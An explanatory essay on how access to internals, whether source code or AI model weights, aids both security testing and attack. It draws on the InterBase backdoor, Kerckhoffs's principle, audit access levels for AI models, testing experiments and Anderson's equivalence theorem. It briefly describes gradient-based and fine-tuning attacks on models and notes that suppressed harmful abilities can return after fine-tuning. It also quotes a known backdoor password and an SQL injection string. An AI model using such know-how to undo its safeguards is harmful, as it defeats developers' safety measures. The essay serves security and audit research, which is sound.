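# Access to Internals in Security Testing: Why It Helps Both Understanding and Attack

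## What counts as access to a system's internals

Security testing is the search for flaws that would let someone make a system break its own security rules. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using one is called an exploit. The search depends partly on what the tester can see. An ordinary user of a program or an AI model sees its inputs and outputs, and the rest is the system's internals. A program's internals are the source code its programmers wrote. A model's internals are the numbers that training produced and the values the model computes on its way to an answer. Many security researchers hold that seeing the internals makes weaknesses easier to find, which helps attackers as well as the people fixing the system. They made this argument first about ciphers, then about software, and now make it about AI models.

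A login program in MITRE's *CWE-798*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows the difference access makes. The program is only a few lines long and compares what the user types with the fixed text "Mew!". It displays "Incorrect Password!" if the two differ and enters a diagnostic mode if they match.

Someone who can only type at the prompt has to guess the password. Even if she knew it had four characters, the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard would give her about 81 million combinations to try. She doesn't know the length, and she may not know that there is a diagnostic mode. Someone with the source code can find the password by reading one line.

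Much the same thing happened with InterBase, a database program from the software company Borland. Versions before 1994 had no access control. When Borland's engineers added it, they kept the account names and encrypted passwords in a special database inside InterBase. The program then had to open that database to check a user, but it had to check a user before it could open the database, as the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (2001). The engineers got around this by writing an account into the code itself, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". Both words are visible in the two lines of source code that appear in *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center. Anyone who could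 reach the server over the network could use the account to alter anything in the database, and customers could neither change the password nor delete the account.

Borland shipped InterBase with that account for more than six years. It published the source code in July 2000, and a programmer from Firebird, a project built on that code, found the account on 18 December, according to HPCwire's *Science and Engineering News* (2001). Firebird fixed its own version, and InterBase's original developer, who had left before the account was added, wrote a free repair program for all the other versions. Schneier notes that within days of the announcement, people were reportedly scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. He adds that nobody knew whether criminals had found the account earlier, and that the outcome would have been very different if the finder had wanted to break in.

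The InterBase case shows the value of reading code, but may overstate it. A fixed password is plain in the source and almost impossible to notice from outside, where the account is typically "not visible outside of the code", as MITRE puts it. MITRE rates outside testing as moderately effective against this weakness, and rates both manual source code review and taking apart the binary, the machine-readable form in which a program ships, as highly effective. So a determined InterBase customer without the source was not limited to testing at the login prompt. Even with the source open, about five months passed before anyone reported the account.

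### Five kinds of access

There are intermediate levels of access between typing at a prompt and holding the whole system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which come from software and security testing, to AI models and adds two terms of its own. Explaining these levels requires a few definitions. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it computes. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing one input. A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how much, and in which direction, a chosen result would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples.

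| Access | What the tester has | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand; automated trial and error; transfer attacks, which the tester works out on a different model whose internals are known |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | All of the above, plus (given those probabilities) attacks that use them as a guide |
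| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the internals through an interface that does not let the weights be copied | All of the above, plus attacks that use gradients, attacks on the activations themselves, study of the model's inner mechanisms, and fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning, without restriction | The same tests as de facto white-box access; the tester can also copy the weights |
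| Outside-the-box | Information about how developers built and deployed the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own testing; reuse of the developer's code |

Grey-box access covers a wide range. For a program, it might mean a record of which parts of the code ran on a given input. For a model, it might mean a few activations, or only the output probabilities. De facto white-box access permits every test that full white-box access permits, but Casper and colleagues class it as a very light shade of grey because the tester never holds the weights and so cannot take a copy of the model.

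Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, rather than a higher level of it. An auditor might have a full set of training documents but no way to query the model. Another might have the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

Black-box access to a commercial product is more limited than it looks. Developers often filter a model's inputs or outputs, and an outside tester can't study these filters separately from the model. If she gets a refusal, she may not be able to tell which component produced it.

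In software testing, "white-box" access means having the source code. In the scheme for AI models, it means having the weights, while source code, documentation and training data count as outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing of a model to judging software without reading or modifying its source code, so in their analogy a model's weights correspond to a program's source code. A company that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training code private has therefore given white-box access without much outside-the-box access, and one that publishes only the training code has done the reverse. The phrase "open source" can obscure this difference, so it helps to ask which files a person can get.

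### What a defender can keep secret

A defender can try to hide a system's design, implementation or key. The design is how the system works. The implementation is the particular program or machine that carries out the design. The key is a value, such as a password or a long random number, that users can choose and replace. Borland's engineers wrote a key into the implementation, so customers could not replace it, and Borland revealed the key when it published the source code.

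The classic rule about these secrets comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of the system (its tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices), not of the key. He reasoned that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, any engagement in which one of them takes part could compromise it. The third requirement is a key that correspondents can remember without written notes and change whenever they like.

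In its modern wording, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should consider everything else public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

A designer can assume that the enemy has the plans without publishing them. Kerckhoffs went further. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He also thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders with their own. This belief is an early version of the claim that knowledge of attacks helps defenders, which is separate from the principle and needs its own evidence.

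The principle suits ciphers because keys make unusually good secrets. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives two reasons. First, people can use different keys in different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas changing an algorithm is hard. Second, if a machine picks the key at random, the defender can work out how much guessing an attacker faces. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the difficulty of guessing an algorithm. Gantmann and Akhawe complain in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people tend to leave out the part about replacing keys when they repeat the principle. That part makes the rest workable, because once the enemy has captured the cipher machine, the key is the only secret left, and its owner can change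 it.

Source code often has no such arrangement. The security an owner hopes to gain from closed code comes mostly from hiding undiscovered flaws. Nobody chose those flaws, and nobody can swap them for new ones every month or calculate how long an attacker will need to find one. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason not to rely on hiding them, but it doesn't settle whether friendly or hostile readers would find them first if the owner published the code. That depends on who looks, how hard, and how fast she can repair what they find.

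Model weights fit Kerckhoffs's principle even less well. An enemy who captures a cipher machine still can't read the messages without the key, but someone who copies a model's weights has the working model, and the owner has no key to change. A comparison from CITP seems apt here: a navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the ship's route secret.

"Security by obscurity" is the usual name for ignoring his advice. According to MITRE's *CWE-656*, a product has this weakness when the strength of a protection depends so heavily on secrecy that anyone who learns its algorithms or key data can defeat it. The InterBase account is a clear case. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from a research centre at Purdue University, is more favourable to obscurity, and was written by someone who accepts part of the blame for spreading the slogan against it in the early 1990s. The essay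 argues that hiding a system's workings makes more work for an attacker, and that the probing needed to get past it may give the attacker away. Most systems already benefit, since a flaw that no hostile person has discovered is not yet doing harm. The objection is that little or no protection remains once the secret is out. MITRE likewise accepts obscurity as one small part of a layered defence, but calls it a significant risk as the main one. The two sources disagree less than the slogan suggests. How much extra work secrecy creates in a given case, and for how long, remains an open question.

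### Code that people wrote, weights that nobody wrote

Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, so they name things and leave comments. In InterBase's source code, the line containing the secret password had the label LOCKSMITH_PASSWORD, so anyone reading it could see that it held a password.

A model's weights are numbers set by a training program rather than written by people. The program usually starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the model's outputs on a huge collection of examples score well. A large model has billions of weights. None has a name or a comment, and no single one corresponds to an instruction such as "refuse this request". People do write the training program and the code that runs the model, but that code shows how the arithmetic is done and reveals very little about how the model will answer a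 particular question.

Weights are useful to a tester mainly for calculation, since reading them reveals little. A model is a long chain of arithmetic, so a tester who has the weights can calculate a gradient showing which small changes to an input would push the output towards the result she wants. Ordinary source code provides nothing quite like this. A login program, for example, rejects a nearly correct password in the same way as a completely wrong one, so a guesser can't tell when she is close.

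Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer who finds a fixed password can eliminate the vulnerability by removing the password and sending users a patch. A model has no such line to delete, so when developers find that it can help with something harmful, they usually try to suppress the ability with more fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite work in which the ability returned after further fine-tuning on a small number of new examples. They also describe the tools for tracing what a model represents internally as imperfect, and thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

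### The argument in four premises

The case for treating access to internals as both useful and dangerous, in AI models as in software, rests on four premises:

1. People who can see a system's internals find its weaknesses more readily than people who can only use it.
2. Making use of internals takes more skill and time than testing from outside.
3. Access that helps testers helps attackers too.
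4. What holds for source code holds for model weights.

Either premise can fail without the other. InterBase supports premise 1, but its flaw was unusually easy to find by reading the code, whereas someone without the code may still find a flaw that makes a program crash. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny of AI models than black-box access alone. They also give some support for premise 2, since fine-tuning a model typically requires carefully configured code and settings, which can take a tester weeks or months of trial to get right. If that is typical, publishing internals gives most people very little, and the benefit goes to those with the staff and time to use them.

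Premise 3 leaves open whether attackers and defenders gain equally. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson traces the dispute over open source back to Kerckhoffs and reports a theorem that opening a system helps both sides equally under standard assumptions about how testing removes flaws. He adds that real systems often depart from those assumptions.

Current arguments about AI depend most on premise 4, and the differences between code and weights give some reason to doubt it. Weights are harder to understand than code, which should slow everyone down, but they also allow calculations that code does not, which may speed attackers up. If the premise is false, decades of experience with open source cannot settle whether to release a model's weights, and the evidence will have to come from models themselves.

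## What source code gives a security tester, and what it costs

Researchers can test premises 1 and 2 most directly on ordinary software, by running white-box and black-box methods on the same program and comparing what they find. Most of these experiments favour the methods that use source code. But the two kinds of method often find different flaws, and some of the apparent advantage of access may come from the particular tools used.

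### One input in four billion

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, give the example of code that runs only if a whole number, i, equals 780234. Suppose that the user types in i and that this code makes the program fail. Programs commonly store such a number in 32 bits, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, values.

A tester who can't see the code and tries values at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to find the right one. At 10 milliseconds per try, that takes about 497 days, and her chance of finding it on the first day is about 0.2%. A tester who can read the line `if (i == 780234)` finds it immediately. Researchers who model open and closed code call the ratio between two such search times the difficulty factor, or λ, which is very large in this example.

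The example slightly overstates the advantage of having source code. A tester who counted up from zero would reach 780234 in just over two hours because the number is small, though a number in the middle of the range would take about eight months. The advantage also depends on how the program computes i. If i were only the last six digits of a longer number, about one input in a million would trigger the fault, and random testing would take under three hours on average. Böhme and Paul say only that such a condition "may (or may not)" be improbable. As with InterBase, a tester without the source could still reverse-engineer the binary.

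Still, the example shows why rare faults matter more in security than in everyday use. Ordinary users might run the program for years without typing 780234, but an attacker who knows the number can type it whenever she likes.

### Four ways to use the code

The oldest method is manual review, in which a person reads the code and looks for mistakes. Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* describes a procedure in which the reviewer first lists what might be wrong, based on the program's specification and knowledge of common flaws. The reviewer searches the code for each item on the list, then reads the whole program, and writes an exploit for every suspected flaw to rule out false alarms. Because reviewers can understand what a program is for, they can notice flaws such as one user being able to open another's account. But they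 overlook some flaws, and they often don't read the frameworks (ready-made code from elsewhere) the program relies on.

Static analysis tools examine source code for flaws without running the program. Ceccato and Scandariato, in *Static Analysis and Penetration Testing from the Perspective of Maintenance Teams*, describe a typical flaw that these tools look for. A web application builds a database command by joining the words "SELECT * FROM Users WHERE UserId =" to whatever the user has typed. If a malicious user types "myUserId; DROP TABLE Suppliers", the database deletes the Suppliers table. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. A static analysis tool can trace the user's text through the code to the line that builds the command and report that line as a flaw. Because the tool doesn't run the program, it may also flag lines that an earlier check has made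 safe, and someone has to separate these false alarms from the real flaws.

Symbolic execution works out which inputs lead to which parts of a program. The tool treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and follows each possible path through the program, recording the condition at every branch. For the fault above, the condition is i = 780234, and a solver finds the answer immediately. But thirty independent yes-or-no choices in a row create more than a billion paths, and some conditions, such as those involving a well-designed cipher, are too hard for any solver.

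Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Its simplest form is black-box testing. Coverage-guided fuzzing is grey-box testing, because the tester adds small pieces of code to the program that record which parts each input reaches. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it slightly to make more inputs.

This helps little if the program compares i with 780234 in a single step, because a near miss reaches no new code. Some fuzzers split the comparison into its four bytes, which for 780234 are 0, 11, 231 and 202, so that each correct byte leads to new code. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that alters one byte at a time needs about a thousand tries in all. At 10 milliseconds each, these take about ten seconds, compared with the black-box tester's 497 days. The search is so much shorter because the recorders show when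 a guess is partly right.

Every automatic method also needs a way to recognise a failure. A fuzzer can detect a crash, but a program may show one customer another customer's messages without crashing. Böhme and Paul note that no practical mechanism can decide, for every input, whether a program's output is correct. Testers therefore use partial rules, for example by writing into the code conditions that must always hold.

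Other flaws lie outside the code. *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing* (Qadir et al., 2025) mentions a 2023 breach of seven terabytes of medical records at the medical testing company Redcliffe Labs, which happened because the company's database had no password. Someone probing the running system could have found this in minutes, while a reviewer could have read all of the company's code without learning it.

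### What each method found in the same programs

Black-box testers usually do penetration testing, which means attacking a running system to find its weaknesses. In *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013), Scandariato, Walden and Joosen had nine participants look for flaws in two open-source blogging applications. The participants found more vulnerabilities with static analysis than with penetration testing, and found them faster. According to Ceccato and Scandariato's summary of the experiment, the participants were master's students, and the two methods produced a similar number of false alarms. In two earlier comparisons, where security experts applied both methods, static analysis also found more real flaws but produced more false alarms.

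Finifter and Wagner compared black-box testing with manual review on nine versions of a small web application, a site where people take a personality test and look for others to meet. Nine professional teams had each written one version in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter reviewed the source code of all nine by hand. The researchers also attacked each running version with Burp Suite Professional, an automated black-box tool, and checked its findings themselves.

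The review found 71 vulnerabilities and Burp Suite found 39. Only 19 were on both lists, which makes 91 in total. Even this overlap is misleading, because 18 of the 19 came from one version, written in Perl, that had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the intruder's script in a site visitor's browser. In the other eight versions, the review found 41 flaws and Burp Suite found 18, with only one in common.

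Burp Suite found more SQL injection flaws than Finifter did, and more "reflected" cross-site scripting, where the site sends the attacker's script back in its reply. An automatic tool is well suited to finding these flaws because it can send hostile input to every page and check the reply. Finifter found more "stored" cross-site scripting, where the site saves the script and shows it to other people later, and more ways around login and permission checks. He also found 16 weaknesses that affected a whole application, none of which Burp Suite found.

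Seven of those 16 were unsafe ways of storing passwords. A visitor to a site can't normally see how its database stores passwords, so finding these flaws depended on reading the code. Another seven left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Testers can often detect that weakness from outside, as the experiment by Qadir and colleagues shows.

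Qadir et al. ran nine free tools on 75 real web applications, mostly from the technology sector and the rest from education and healthcare. Four of the tools analysed source code and five attacked the running applications. For each kind of flaw, the researchers counted the applications in which only the source-code tools found it, only the attack tools found it, or both did.

| Kind of flaw | Source-code tools only | Black-box tools only | Both |
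|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Improper authentication | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 36 | 0 | 38 |
| SQL injection | 17 | 0 | 56 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 1 | 27 | 45 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Vulnerable or outdated components | 1 | 58 | 0 |

The first row shows the same pattern as the InterBase case, on a larger scale. The request forgery row reverses Finifter and Wagner's result, with a black-box tool finding the weakness in 65 applications and no source-code tool finding it in any. Whether a method catches this weakness seems to depend more on what the tool's makers designed it to look for than on access to the code.

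These counts also need caution because they come from the tools' own reports, and nobody checked them all for false alarms. In the same applications, the source-code tool Yasca reported 13,797 cases of cross-site scripting, Progpilot 3,436, Snyk 823 and SonarQube none. All four scanned the same code, so differences this large must come from the tools. Some of the researchers' broader categories are even less reliable. In one employee-records application, SQL injection counted as "injection" when Yasca found it and as "broken access control" when the black-box tool ZAP found it. This weakens the paper's advice to rely on black-box tools for broken access control, which they reported in all 75 applications and no other tools reported at all.

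All these experiments also vary access and technique together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A cleaner test would give testers of equal skill the same time and tools, and let only half of them see the source code. Even so, the results support premise 1 for several important kinds of flaw, including stored passwords and credentials written into code. They don't support the stronger claim that a tester with the code will find everything an outsider would.

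### Finding a flaw and fixing it

For repairing a known flaw, source code may matter less than a good demonstration of the attack. Ceccato and Scandariato tested this with 12 master's students and two blogging applications, Pebble and Roller, each around 60,000 lines long. Every student had the source code and was supposed to repair two known vulnerabilities in each application, but the type of report describing the flaw varied. A static analysis report gave the line of code at fault, the type of flaw and its likely severity. A penetration testing report gave the web address to attack, the malicious input to use and the steps to follow.

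| Application | Type of report | Correct repairs | Wrong repairs | Correct repairs per hour (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | Static analysis | 5 | 7 | 1.19 |
| Pebble | Penetration testing | 2 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Roller | Static analysis | 3 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Roller | Penetration testing | 8 | 0 | 2.81 |

On Roller, students with penetration testing reports made no wrong repairs and worked more than three times as fast. The difference in speed was statistically significant, but the difference in correctness fell just short of significance. On Pebble, students with these reports were slower and less accurate, but neither difference was significant. Ceccato and Scandariato suggest that a penetration testing report helps because it gives the developer an attack she can run before and after changing the code to see whether the repair worked.

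That explanation is plausible, but the students who did better may simply have been the stronger group. The same group did better both times, with static analysis reports for Pebble and penetration testing reports for Roller. Some students also skipped the second session, on Roller, and the researchers suspect that they were the weakest.

Six of the eight students who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the static analysis report made the cause of a flaw easier to understand. They were evenly split on which report made it easier to devise a repair. A developer would do best with both, because the static analysis report shows where the flaw is and the other provides a test for the repair.

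### What it costs to read and analyse code

Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes reviewing each of the nine versions. He read about 21,000 lines in 26 hours and found 2.7 vulnerabilities an hour. The programs were small, each written in 30 hours. At the same pace, one pass through an application the size of Pebble (56,000 lines) would take about 69 hours. Finifter and Wagner consider the cost of a black-box tool small compared with that of a manual review.

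Automatic source-code tools generally take less machine time than black-box tools. In the tests by Qadir and colleagues, a source-code tool took 5 to 15 minutes to scan one application. Of the five black-box tools, one took 10 minutes, one took an hour, and three took about six hours each. Black-box tools can take longer because they have to send inputs to a running site and wait for the replies.

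Yasca listed 19,465 high-severity flaws in the 75 applications, an average of about 260 each. At five minutes per flaw, a developer would need more than 21 hours to review one application. Qadir and colleagues therefore recommend checking such findings by hand and using the tools on limited sections of code. Source-code tools can save a tester hours of scanning, but sorting the results can take days unless she can quickly tell which alarms to ignore.

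It is less clear how much skill this takes, but for at least one reviewer, Finifter, oversights and unread code explained more of the missed flaws than lack of skill did. Of the 20 flaws that he missed and Burp Suite found, eight were similar to flaws he had found in the same version, so he evidently knew what to look for and overlooked them. Another eight were in framework code that he hadn't read. Only the remaining four might show a gap in his knowledge.

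He didn't find noticeably more flaws when he reviewed more slowly, either. His pace ranged from 302 to 1,605 lines an hour, but nine reviews are too few to rule out an effect. Among Ceccato and Scandariato's 12 students, self-reported experience with Java, with security or in industry didn't significantly predict who would make correct repairs, but with so few students only a very large effect would have shown up. Neither experiment had several reviewers search the same code independently, which is needed to measure how much reviewers differ. These experiments therefore support the part of premise 2 about time, at least for manual review, much better than the part about skill.

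### How slow can a clever test be?

Analysing code before each test takes time, so a tester who does it runs fewer tests than one who picks inputs at random. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul cite earlier experiments in which random tests found nearly as many errors as tests chosen to cover every class of input. They give a mathematical limit on how long the analysis can take before random testing becomes the better choice, and they develop this result further in a later paper.

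One model of testing divides all possible inputs to a program into groups, so that within a group either every input reveals the same error or none reveals an error. Testing one input is then enough to check its whole group. Random testing picks any input with equal probability and takes one unit of time per test, but often picks from a group it has already tested. Systematic testing picks from a new group every time, but takes c units of time per test because choosing the input requires analysis. A tester reaches confidence x when the groups she has sampled contain at least a share x of all inputs.

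Suppose a program's inputs fall into 100 groups of equal size, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 80 units, random testing has covered about 55% of the inputs and systematic testing 40%. Both reach about 80% after 160 units. Systematic testing covers all the inputs after 200 units, when random testing has covered about 87% and most of its new tests fall in groups it has already covered.

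The general result concerns the largest c at which systematic testing can still reach confidence x first. Böhme and Paul show that for large numbers of tests, whatever the program, it is at most about

c = 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and x is at least 63%. To get there, they express the break-even cost as ln(u/(1 − x)) / (x · u), where u is the number of groups multiplied by the smallest group's share of the inputs. This is largest when u = e(1 − x), and putting that value back in gives the formula.

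For 90% confidence, the denominator is 2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.245, so c is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing will probably reach 90% first. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 37 times the length of a random test, because more of the random tests repeat groups already tested as fewer untested groups remain.

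The formula gives only an upper limit, so systematic testing can be less efficient than random testing even below it. With groups of equal size, the actual break-even point at 90% confidence is about 2.6 times, or 26 milliseconds. Böhme and Paul also ran 24,000 simulations with 1,000 groups of inputs, dividing the inputs among the groups in four ways. At 99% confidence, systematic testing was never more efficient if its tests took more than seven times as long, although the formula gives a limit of 37 times.

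However, confidence in this sense is a poor measure of security because it gives every input equal weight, even though some inputs matter more to an attacker. In the program that fails at 780234, a single test with any other number covers every input but one, so the tester reaches more than 99.9999999% confidence without finding the fault.

Böhme and Paul's second question, which method finds more errors in a fixed time, suits security better. In one of their simulations, most groups each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same total time.

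The paper also includes an example with symbolic execution. A program has a million paths, and the least likely path has one chance in 100 million of running on a random input. The tester has an hour to try as many paths as possible, and a random test takes 10 milliseconds. Symbolic execution is worth choosing only if each of its tests takes less than about one second, again about 100 times as long as a random test. The time worth spending on analysis therefore depends heavily on how rare the triggering inputs are.

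All this assumes ideal systematic testing, which never samples a group twice and never misses one. Real tools repeat some groups and miss others, because nobody knows the true groups in advance. The model also keeps the time per test constant, but the last unexplored parts of a program are the hardest to reach. For both reasons, a real tool probably has to be faster than the limits suggest. The model also assumes that random testing draws evenly from all inputs, which few real generators do, and that errors are repeatable and the tester can recognise them. It counts the time to produce, run and check a test, but not the weeks a person might spend learning an unfamiliar program.

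### When the code is worth having

Source access is most useful when a flaw has a rare trigger, such as the number 780234, or leaves no trace in the program's output, as with badly stored passwords. A tester without the source could spend months looking for either kind of flaw and not find it, so even a slow and expensive review is worthwhile if the flaw would do serious harm. When many inputs trigger a flaw, a black-box tool will often find it for much less money. To find a missing database password or a badly configured server, a tester has to examine the running system, even if she also has the source code.

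The order of work matters too. Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when random testing is expected to take longer to reach a new group than a systematic test would. If the groups are equal and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, the hybrid switches once random testing has covered half the groups. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. For the same reason, it makes little sense to pay a reviewer to find flaws that a tool could have caught overnight.

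Finifter and Wagner similarly advise that an organisation with little money can reasonably start with black-box testing alone, and that one that can afford a manual review should add black-box testing, since the extra cost is small and the tool will probably find something the reviewer missed. Reviewers can then concentrate on the code that handles passwords and permissions, where Burp Suite did worst. AI systems that review code may change these costs, but combining methods would still make sense as long as each finds flaws the others miss.

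## Whether opening code helps attackers more than defenders

A reader who finds a flaw in published source code can report it or exploit it. Under premise 3, access helps both defenders and attackers, but anyone deciding whether to publish needs to know who gains more. Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute, usually say defenders do, while their opponents say attackers do.

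### The two traditional claims

The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for openness in a line Anderson quotes as "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". A flaw that one programmer misses may be obvious to another, so with enough readers, somebody will spot each flaw quickly and somebody will know how to fix it.

Opponents reply that attackers can also read published code and use it to find ways in. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), quotes a paper from the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, an American think tank, which warns that once software is public "potential hackers have also had the opportunity to study the software closely".

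Both sides of the debate agree that access to source code speeds up the search for flaws. They disagree about how many attackers and defenders are searching, and about whether fixes reach users before attacks do.

### Anderson's equivalence theorem

Anderson's proof that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally starts with how testing improves a program. Engineers had long known that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it averages 100,000 hours between failures.

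Suppose each hour of testing has a small chance, ε, of exposing a particular flaw, so the flaw takes 1/ε hours to appear on average. If programmers fix every flaw as soon as it appears, the chance that this one remains after t hours is e^(−εt). While it remains, it adds ε to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution after t hours is ε · e^(−εt).

After 1,000 hours of testing, a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to appear adds an expected one failure in about 2,700 hours. A flaw that takes 100 hours adds only one in about 2.2 million hours, because it is almost certainly gone. A flaw that takes 100,000 hours is almost certainly still there, but it causes a failure only about once in 100,000 hours. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes from flaws that take roughly as long to find as the testers have spent looking.

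The total depends on how many flaws of each kind the program has. In Anderson's model, a large program has about as many flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours to appear as flaws that take 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on over a wide range. In mathematical terms, the density of flaws at ε is K/ε, where K is a constant that is larger for worse code. Adding up all the contributions gives

failure rate = ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

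Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every search take λ times as long. Testers without the source do only t/λ hours' worth of testing in t hours, so they leave more flaws behind. Someone with the source would then find flaws at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But attackers without the source are λ times slower, so their rate is K/t, the same as if everyone had the code.

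The table shows all four combinations for a program with K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, when λ is 4. Anderson cites an estimate by the software researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

| Who has the source code | Rate at which attackers find flaws | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | K/t | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | K/t | 10,000 hours |
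| Testers only | K/(λt) | 40,000 hours |
| Attackers only | λK/t | 2,500 hours |

The proof assumes that a program has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers and attackers find them at random, and that programmers fix each one immediately without adding new ones. Anderson compares his theorem to one in economics, which shows that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. When European governments auctioned mobile phone licences, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. The auction theorem was still useful, because the designers could use it to work out which conditions to check.

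### When only the attackers lack the code

A company that sells closed software has its own source code, so the third row of the table describes its position better than the second. Opening the code has an immediate downside for the company, and Anderson's formulas can be used to calculate how much outside help would make up for it, though he doesn't derive the result himself.

Suppose the company has tested its program for T hours with the source. While the code stays closed, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λT). If the company publishes the code and outsiders test it for X hours, attackers have the source too, and their rate is K/(T + X). Opening the code lowers the attackers' rate only if T + X is greater than λT, which means that

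X > (λ − 1) · T.

If λ is 4, the open program becomes harder to attack than the closed one only after outsiders have tested it for more than three times as long as the company did. With 10,000 hours of company testing and K = 1, an attacker needs 40,000 hours to find a flaw in the closed program. Publishing the code immediately cuts this to 10,000 hours, and the figure returns to 40,000 only after outsiders have tested for 30,000 hours.

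Outsiders also test closed programs, so publication has to attract (λ − 1) · T hours of testing beyond what they would have spent anyway. Each hour of testing adds one hour to the time an attacker needs, whether both the tester and the attacker have the source or neither does.

This is also why Anderson expects the company's head start to fade. Companies often send a product to beta testers, outsiders who try it before its general release. Suppose 50 employees each test the product for 1,000 hours with the source, and λ is as high as 100. If 20,000 beta testers then use the product for 40 hours a week without the source, they match the employees' contribution in just over six weeks. After a few years, most of the testing has come from outside whether the code is open or closed, and the difference between the two is small.

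In that argument, an hour of ordinary use counts as much as an hour of searching for security flaws, which overrates ordinary use. When a flaw has a rare trigger, such as the number 780234, the time the company spends working with the source code still matters a lot, and so does keeping attackers from reading it.

Code quality can shift the balance the other way. Anderson reports a common belief that programmers write more carefully when they know others will read their work, which would lower K. If K were half as large for open code, the outside testing needed at λ = 4 would fall from three times the company's hours to an equal number. But publishing an old program would not bring this benefit, because its code was not written in the open.

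λ also varies widely between flaws. It is enormous for a password written into the code, but may be close to 1 for a flaw that an automatic black-box tool finds overnight. It also changes over time. Better tools for reverse-engineering binaries lower it, and AI systems that find flaws, which prompted some owners to close their code in 2026, may raise or lower it.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson lists more than a dozen ways in which real systems depart from the theorem. The most important is probably the delay between discovering a flaw and repairing it. The formula K/t describes a program after long testing and repair, but attackers can exploit even a short delay. Open code gives them a faster start. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source code to see whether it applies there, while checking Windows means building test cases and tools.

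Whether that matters depends on how fast defenders are, and they have often been slow. One study found that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing patches because a patch may break an important system. According to Anderson, most network attacks in the early 2000s used publicly known flaws that already had patches. Neither keeping code closed nor finding more flaws does much against such attacks.

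Flaws are also often related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks protected the PINs of their customers' cards with specialised processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied in about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity seems to have protected the processors for those two decades, but it also meant that nobody had repaired the related flaws before the attacks began. Defenders can also benefit when flaws are related. Once it was clear that many attacks overflowed the same area of a computer's memory, researchers could build general defences against all of them.

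Under the theorem, every hour of testing counts equally, but hostile testers are much more effective than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who had no legal way to subscribe, worked hard to break the encryption. They attacked the system despite its closed code, which only meant that they weren't working for the defence.

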